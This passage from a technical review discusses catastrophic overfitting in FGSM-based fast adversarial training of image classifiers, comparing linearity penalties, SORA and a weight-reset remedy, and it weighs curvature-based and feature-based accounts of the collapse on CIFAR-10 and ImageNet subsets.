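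Later methods have mostly tried to keep the loss linear with less computation. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the linearisation error at the point reached by a single-step attack. This error jumped when FGSM training collapsed, but stayed negligible throughout TRADES training. Their best version scored 45.8 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.1 for GradAlign, and took less than half as long per epoch. It also scored higher than their seven-step PGD network, which reached 43.4, but that network was a weak baseline. The baseline's accuracy under PGD was 43.9 per cent, 6 points below the ten-step result of Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

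Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced ELLE, a linearity penalty that avoids differentiating through a gradient, in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*. They found that adjusting the penalty's strength during training helped most at large perturbation budgets.

Teymourian and colleagues leave the loss alone and adapt the attack to its curvature. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient at the end. FGSM training already computes nearly everything needed for the ratio

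$$v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

which compares the slope along the step at its end with the slope at its start. If the loss is linear, $v = 1$. If it is quadratic along a step of length $\alpha_0$, the slope reaches zero at a distance of $\alpha_0/(1-v)$. For network B, the slope goes from 0.7 to −0.7 over a step of 8, so $v = -1$ and the formula gives 4, exactly where the loss peaks. Their method, SORA, keeps a running average of $v$ and uses the formula to set the longest step in the next batch. The actual step for each input value is a random fraction of that length. They report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse across datasets and architectures with one fixed group of settings.

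Each epoch, Pan's remedy checks PGD accuracy on held-out images and, if it has fallen too far, replaces the weights with their running average. The training method also penalises differences between the logits for clean and perturbed images, but half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. With the reset, none collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5 per cent over four runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6 per cent for a method that replaces FGSM's sign step with one based on a different norm and uses 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM training. When the same recipe used the sign step, one of three runs collapsed.

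These methods have not made the problem obsolete. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

### The dispute over cause

Researchers broadly agree that the loss becomes highly non-linear and that FGSM then stops working. They disagree about whether lost linearity always leads to failure and about what causes it.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggests that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. In a five-layer convolutional network trained at 16/255, robustness recovered later in training although local linearity stayed near zero. The evidence comes from one small architecture, and a highly curved loss can also cause the attack used to measure robustness to miss adversarial examples. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed this on a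 modified 100-class subset of ImageNet, where PGD failed against the collapsed networks but AutoAttack succeeded.

They attribute the collapse to features in the data. They added a faint class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and varied its strength $\beta$. FGSM training does not normally collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, but with the patterns added it collapsed when $\beta$ was close to the budget. The network did not use patterns that were much weaker than this, and it could be robust using much stronger ones alone.

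To find out which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the networks on images with no pattern and on images with the pattern of another class. At $\beta = 8/255$ and a budget of 6/255, the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original image content. The FGSM-trained network did the same until about epoch 8, then collapsed and relied only on the patterns, as an ordinarily trained network does. The researchers conclude that combining the two kinds of features requires a more non-linear network, and that this extra curvature makes FGSM ineffective, so the network can return to the easy features.

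A control experiment supports the first part of this account. The researchers removed from each image any component that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the patterns with the image content. Curvature then stayed low under both training methods, and FGSM training did not collapse at any tested setting.

The evidence for unmodified images is weaker. Removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from zero to 47.0 per cent, close to the 49.7 per cent of PGD training on the same filtered images. At 16/255, filtering did not help. The feature account is partly compatible with the linearity account, because it explains why curvature grows, and the network loses its robustness only after that curvature makes FGSM ineffective as an attack.

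Other studies also use features to explain the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) shows that penalties on differences in a network's internal features can either prevent the collapse or induce it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that features shared between classes almost vanish during the collapse, but this loss could be a consequence of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a hidden pattern that determines the predicted label. This would help explain why accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed accuracy on clean images, since FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation.

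Pan questions whether the training loss drives the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the FGSM training loss by at most 7.5 per cent, but removed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, rather than towards a better solution. Along this direction, the loss stayed nearly flat in weight space while becoming sharply curved in input space.

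This conflicts with the simple account that a network curves its loss surface because doing so lowers the training loss. But two observations suggest that the objective contributes somewhat to the curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double during the collapse, which should normally come with a much lower FGSM loss. Pan also reports that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent direction, which we would not expect of random drift. The drift eventually shifts the average too, so resetting the weights does not work there.
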